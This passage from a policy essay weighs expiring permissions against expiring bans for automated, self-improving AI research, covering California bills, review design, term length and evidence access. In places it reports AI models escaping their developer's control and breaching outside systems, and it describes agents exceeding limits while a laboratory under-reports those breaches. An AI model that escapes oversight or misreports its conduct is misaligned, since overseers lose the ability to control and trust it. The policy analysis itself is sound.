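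California may act sooner than Congress. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom recommended giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office. On 7 December state lawmakers introduced a package that includes a "temporary moratorium" on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). "Temporary" could mean that the moratorium ends on a set date or when a condition is met.

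The same day, state senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented a bill with two limits that the state's emergency services office would review and adjust every quarter. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the largest laboratories could devote only a set share of their computing power to recursive self-improvement and would have to wait before using a new model internally to train others.

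| Law or proposal | What it limits | When it ends | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's AI Policy Act | Businesses that use AI with customers | 1 July 2027 | The duties end |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft | State laws on how developers build AI | After three years | States can regulate again |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Advanced AI development | When a regulator has rules and reviews in place | The pause continues |
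| Khanna's planned ban | Self-improving AI | When safeguards exist and an agency approves | The ban continues |
| Data centre moratorium | New AI data centres | When a law expressly ends it | The moratorium continues |

### What a deadlock would do

No general law in the United States forbids automated AI research, so a legislature that wanted an expiring permission would first have to ban the research and then exempt some of it for a time. An expiring ban would probably be easier to pass, because it needs only one step and laboratories would expect to regain their freedom on a known date.

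An expiring permission and an expiring ban have opposite effects when politicians disagree. In the three-gate example from the first section, with even odds at each gate, a renewal passes one time in eight. Seven times in eight, then, automated AI research would be forbidden after a permission expired and allowed after a ban expired. People who worry most about such research should therefore prefer an expiring permission, and people who worry most about losing its benefits should prefer an expiring ban. A pause like Sanders and Casar's also favours the cautious side in a deadlock, because Congress could prolong it by failing to fund the new regulator, even if most members wanted the research to resume under rules.

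Israel's moratorium on human cloning is the closest precedent for an expiring ban on research. The Knesset kept renewing it and eventually widened it. This record is encouraging, but hardly any company stood to profit from cloning people. Some of the richest companies in the world would oppose a ban on automated AI research at every renewal, and they could end it just by blocking the renewal bill.

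The default also affects who wants to produce evidence. A laboratory whose permission is about to expire needs a majority to renew it, so it has a reason to show that its experiments are safe, whereas a laboratory that wants to resume experiments when a ban expires gains from delay and confusion. Since laboratories hold most of the evidence, this is a strong argument for an expiring permission over an expiring ban, although a laboratory that needs votes also has a reason to hide its failures.

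### An invented example: twelve months of unattended experiments

Suppose a state forbids AI agents to run large training experiments unless a person approves each run before it starts. The legislature then lets one laboratory's agents run them without that approval from 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2028, up to a cap on computing power. No legislature has proposed this arrangement, but the record suggests how to fill in the details.

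Permanent legislative staff should do the review and report by 1 March, four months before the permission ends. Texas legislators had staff reports of this kind before they abolished the lottery commission.

The laboratory should give the reviewers a log of every run. Each month it should publish how many runs its agents started, how much computing power they used, and how often an agent went outside its limits. The reviewers can keep code and model designs confidential, but all legislators should be able to read the full report and discuss it with their staff. Most House members did not have this kind of access to the facts when they extended Section 215 in 2011.

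The law should specify in advance which findings would count against renewal. Israel's law on voluntary national service did not, so officials argued at its first renewal about what to measure. A law on automated AI research might count it against renewal if a laboratory's agents broke their limits more than twice as often as the laboratory reported.

Suppose the agents complete 4,000 runs before the review, and the laboratory reports that an agent broke a limit in 20 of them. The reviewers check 400 runs at random and find six breaches. At that rate, there would be about 60 in total, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be from about 20 to 130. The reviewers therefore check 1,600 runs and find 24 breaches. The estimate is still 60, but the plausible range narrows to roughly 40 to 90, so the laboratory has almost certainly missed or concealed many breaches. If each log takes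 half an hour to check, the larger check takes 800 hours, compared with 500 hours for a typical state sunset review in Stephens's survey.

Members should be able to amend the permission's terms, which Canada's MPs could not do in 2007. After a finding like the one above, a legislature might let small experiments continue unattended but require a person to approve any run that used more than a tenth of the cap. It would need a bill rather than a yes-or-no motion to make those changes.

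If the permission lapses, the agents should not start new runs, and the laboratory should have 14 days to stop the current ones or put staff in charge of them. Developers normally save copies of a model during training, so stopping a run doesn't have to destroy the work. Section 702's transition clause allowed nine months, which weakened the pressure on Congress to decide.

Finally, the law should allow one stopgap extension of no more than 30 days, by recorded vote, and only after the reviewers have reported. The two stopgaps for Section 702 in 2026 gave Congress more time to negotiate but brought the public little new evidence. A legislature can override this rule by passing another law, as Congress waives its own budget rules, but having to change the law openly would make a second extension harder for members to defend.

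These terms give the legislature a realistic choice between renewing the permission, narrowing it and letting it end. If it renewed the permission unchanged despite the missing breaches, and nobody explained why, the review would have been a formality, which good drafting can expose but not prevent.

### How often to decide

The length of the term matters more for AI than for most subjects. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that the share of research tasks taking a person two to four hours that its agents completed without help rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October.

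The table gives a rough projection of how quickly a permission could become outdated. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) nearly tripled in those seven months, from 0.30 to 0.85, and the table assumes that they keep rising at that rate after October. It also assumes that every renewal vote carries a 5 percent risk of an accidental lapse, in which the legislature wants to renew but runs out of time.

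| Time between votes | Success rate when the first term ends | Votes in 12 years | Chance of at least one accidental lapse in 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 57% | 48 | 91% |
| 1 year | 84% | 12 | 46% |
| 2 years | 97% | 6 | 26% |
| 12 years | Near 100% | 1 | 5% |

The projection rests on two figures from one company. As agents improve, researchers may also give them harder tasks, which would slow the rise. The average combines very different success rates. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code that serves models to users. Permission for one kind of work may therefore need review much sooner than permission for another.

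Even so, a 12-year cycle like the one Texas uses for its agencies is clearly too long. Rules due for their first review in 2026 would date from 2014. The two-year term that Congress gave Section 702 in 2024 is better, but in two years agents might go from failing more than half of these tasks to failing about one in thirty. Legislators would then be renewing a very different activity from the one they approved.

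The right time limit may also get shorter as AI does more of the research. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) cites a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that progress in Anthropic's models has roughly doubled in speed, mainly because AI now does a larger share of development. At that pace, a one-year term covers as much change as a two-year term did before.

Very short terms have their own drawbacks. The two stopgaps of 2026 show how much of a legislature's time a disputed renewal can take, and members who face a vote every three months will probably start passing clean renewals. Staff time is a smaller problem. If a review takes 800 hours, yearly reviews of five laboratories take 4,000 hours, or the work of two or three people. Finding reviewers who understand the experiments may be harder than paying them, and Becker said the cost of independent evaluation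 under the California bill was still uncertain.

Outdated rules can also do harm by being too loose or too strict. A cap on computing power set when agents failed half their tasks may be too loose once they rarely fail, because they can do much more with the same computing power. Or the agents may have become reliable enough that requiring people to approve every run wastes their time.

Reporting evidence, adjusting the limits and voting on renewal can follow different schedules. Becker and Bonta's bill already has monthly reports and quarterly adjustments, and a legislature could add a yearly renewal vote. This would keep the rules fairly current while risking an accidental lapse only once a year. The agency could still gradually loosen the limits between votes, a problem known as bureaucratic drift. To guard against this, the law could let the agency tighten the limits on its own but require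 a vote to relax them.

A permission could also end early if the agents passed a stated threshold. On the projection above, their success rate would reach 70 percent about seven months after October, well before a yearly vote. But the laboratory would probably run the test, and it could delay it or choose tasks that kept the score low. Molloy and colleagues' preference for plain dates is sensible here too, so a threshold should supplement a fixed date, and someone outside the laboratory should measure the result.

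### When the laboratory holds the evidence

Berman's complaint that Congress reviewed counterterrorism powers with incomplete information could easily apply to AI. Reviewers would depend on the laboratory for its logs, its tests and much of the expertise needed to interpret them. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Bonta said that experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's control and breached other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, and Focal News reports that OpenAI later admitted to 79 more incidents in which it lost control of a model or a model reached outside networks. A legislature that voted before that disclosure would have badly underestimated the problem.

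Compulsory disclosure can reveal only what a laboratory knows, and the laboratory may not know the answers itself. Kornbluh quotes a warning in Anthropic's filing to sell shares that the company "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify".

Legislators can reduce the first problem by putting independent auditors inside the laboratories. Khanna's bill would require them in every frontier laboratory, have them report directly to a federal agency, and make it a crime to disable logging or safeguards. The PATRIOT Act's outside critics had no such access before 2013. However, auditors who spend years at one company may come to share its outlook, and Colorado's review office shows that legislatures often accept reviewers who are close to the people they review.

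The second problem is a reason to choose an expiring permission over an expiring ban. When nobody can tell whether unattended experiments are safe, the legislature has to decide who bears the burden of that uncertainty. An expiring permission puts it on the laboratory, which has to stop when the permission lapses, rather than on everyone who might be harmed if the research goes wrong.

### When rivals keep going

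A lapse is more damaging when a laboratory has close competitors. Suppose unattended experiments let a laboratory do three months' work in two. It would then lose one month's work in a two-month lapse, provided its staff could still run experiments themselves. That loss is small if the nearest rival is a year behind, but serious if the rival is six weeks behind.

Legislators would treat warnings about China as they once treated warnings about terrorism. If most members believe that even a short lapse would give a foreign competitor the lead, a laboratory can refuse every condition and wait for them to give in. The expiry date would then give the legislature little bargaining power, and renewal would become routine. A single state would face more pressure, since a laboratory might move its experiments elsewhere.

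If every laboratory's permission expired on the same date, a lapse would not favour one American company over another, but the laboratories would lobby together for renewal. With separate dates, a laboratory's rivals might want its permission to lapse, and could give legislators useful criticism of its safety record as well as self-interested complaints. Becker said his bill would apply to only five laboratories, so either arrangement would be practical.

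International agreements would further reduce the drawbacks of a time limit. Khanna's bill and Sanders and Casar's bill would both direct the government to seek such agreements, and the campaign group ControlAI told Pinsent Masons that it was working with legislators in several places on bans on superintelligence. These are only aims for now. Kornbluh reports that President Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology.

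A quicker remedy is to narrow the permission. If its expiry stops only unattended experiments, and staff can still approve runs one at a time, a lapse slows the laboratory without closing it. Legislators are more likely to let the permission expire if the effect is that limited. Congress let Section 215 lapse in 2020 partly because a narrower version of the power remained, and a legislature dealing with an AI company may also need reassurance that some of the work can continue.

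### Company checkpoints and public votes

A laboratory can set its own checkpoints, at which managers decide whether agents may do more without supervision. These have advantages over a legislative vote because managers can meet the week a new model performs unexpectedly and can see all the evidence. Managers can also copy the useful part of a sunset clause by making each internal permission expire unless someone signs a new one.

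But company checkpoints lack the accountability that Hamilton wanted. Nobody outside the company can vote against the managers who approved an experiment, and the public may never learn that they approved it. Newsom complained that leaving regulation to the companies meant "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". The managers who would have to stop the research also answer to investors who want it to continue.

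Publishing each decision, with the reasons and any dissent, would help outsiders judge it but would not give them a vote. Checkpoints seem most useful between the legislature's decisions, when they can catch problems too urgent to wait. A legislature could require them as a condition of the permission and have its reviewers check whether managers ever refused a request. Approving all of 50 requests would not prove that a company was careless, just as a long run of renewals does not prove that a legislature was, but the reviewers would want to compare the approvals with the test results.

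### Where the comparison with legislatures fails

When a surveillance power lapses, officials can no longer use it to collect new records, and when a licensing board closes, people can practise the trade without its approval. A lapse undoes less in automated AI research, because the laboratory keeps the models its AI agents trained during the permitted year and whatever they discovered about training better ones. If the year's work produced a dangerous system, the permission would expire too late to prevent it. Legislators would need separate rules on how the laboratory stores and uses the results, and those rules should not expire with the permission.

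Gersen's argument that legislators will know more about a risk at the second decision is also weaker here. It suited terrorism insurance, where the danger stayed much the same. With automated AI research, a year of evidence mostly concerns agents that the laboratory has already replaced. Legislators may know a good deal about the old agents and still be as unsure about the new ones as they were at the start. Temporary permission is still safer than permanent permission in that case, mainly because it forces a new decision and less because that decision will be better informed.

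An expiry date would also be harder to enforce against a laboratory than against a government agency. An agency usually stops using a power when it expires, because its lawyers tell it to and a court may exclude evidence it collects afterwards. A laboratory could continue unattended experiments inside its own data centres, where they would look much like supervised ones. The date would have little effect unless inspectors could tell the two apart, so a legislature should make sure they can before relying on it.

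The record also comes from subjects that changed slowly compared with AI. No legislature studied here has had to renew a permission for an activity whose success rate doubled in seven months. The findings about secrecy, transition clauses and must-pass bills should still apply fairly well to AI, because they concern how legislators behave under a deadline, but the record is a much weaker guide to how long a permission should last.
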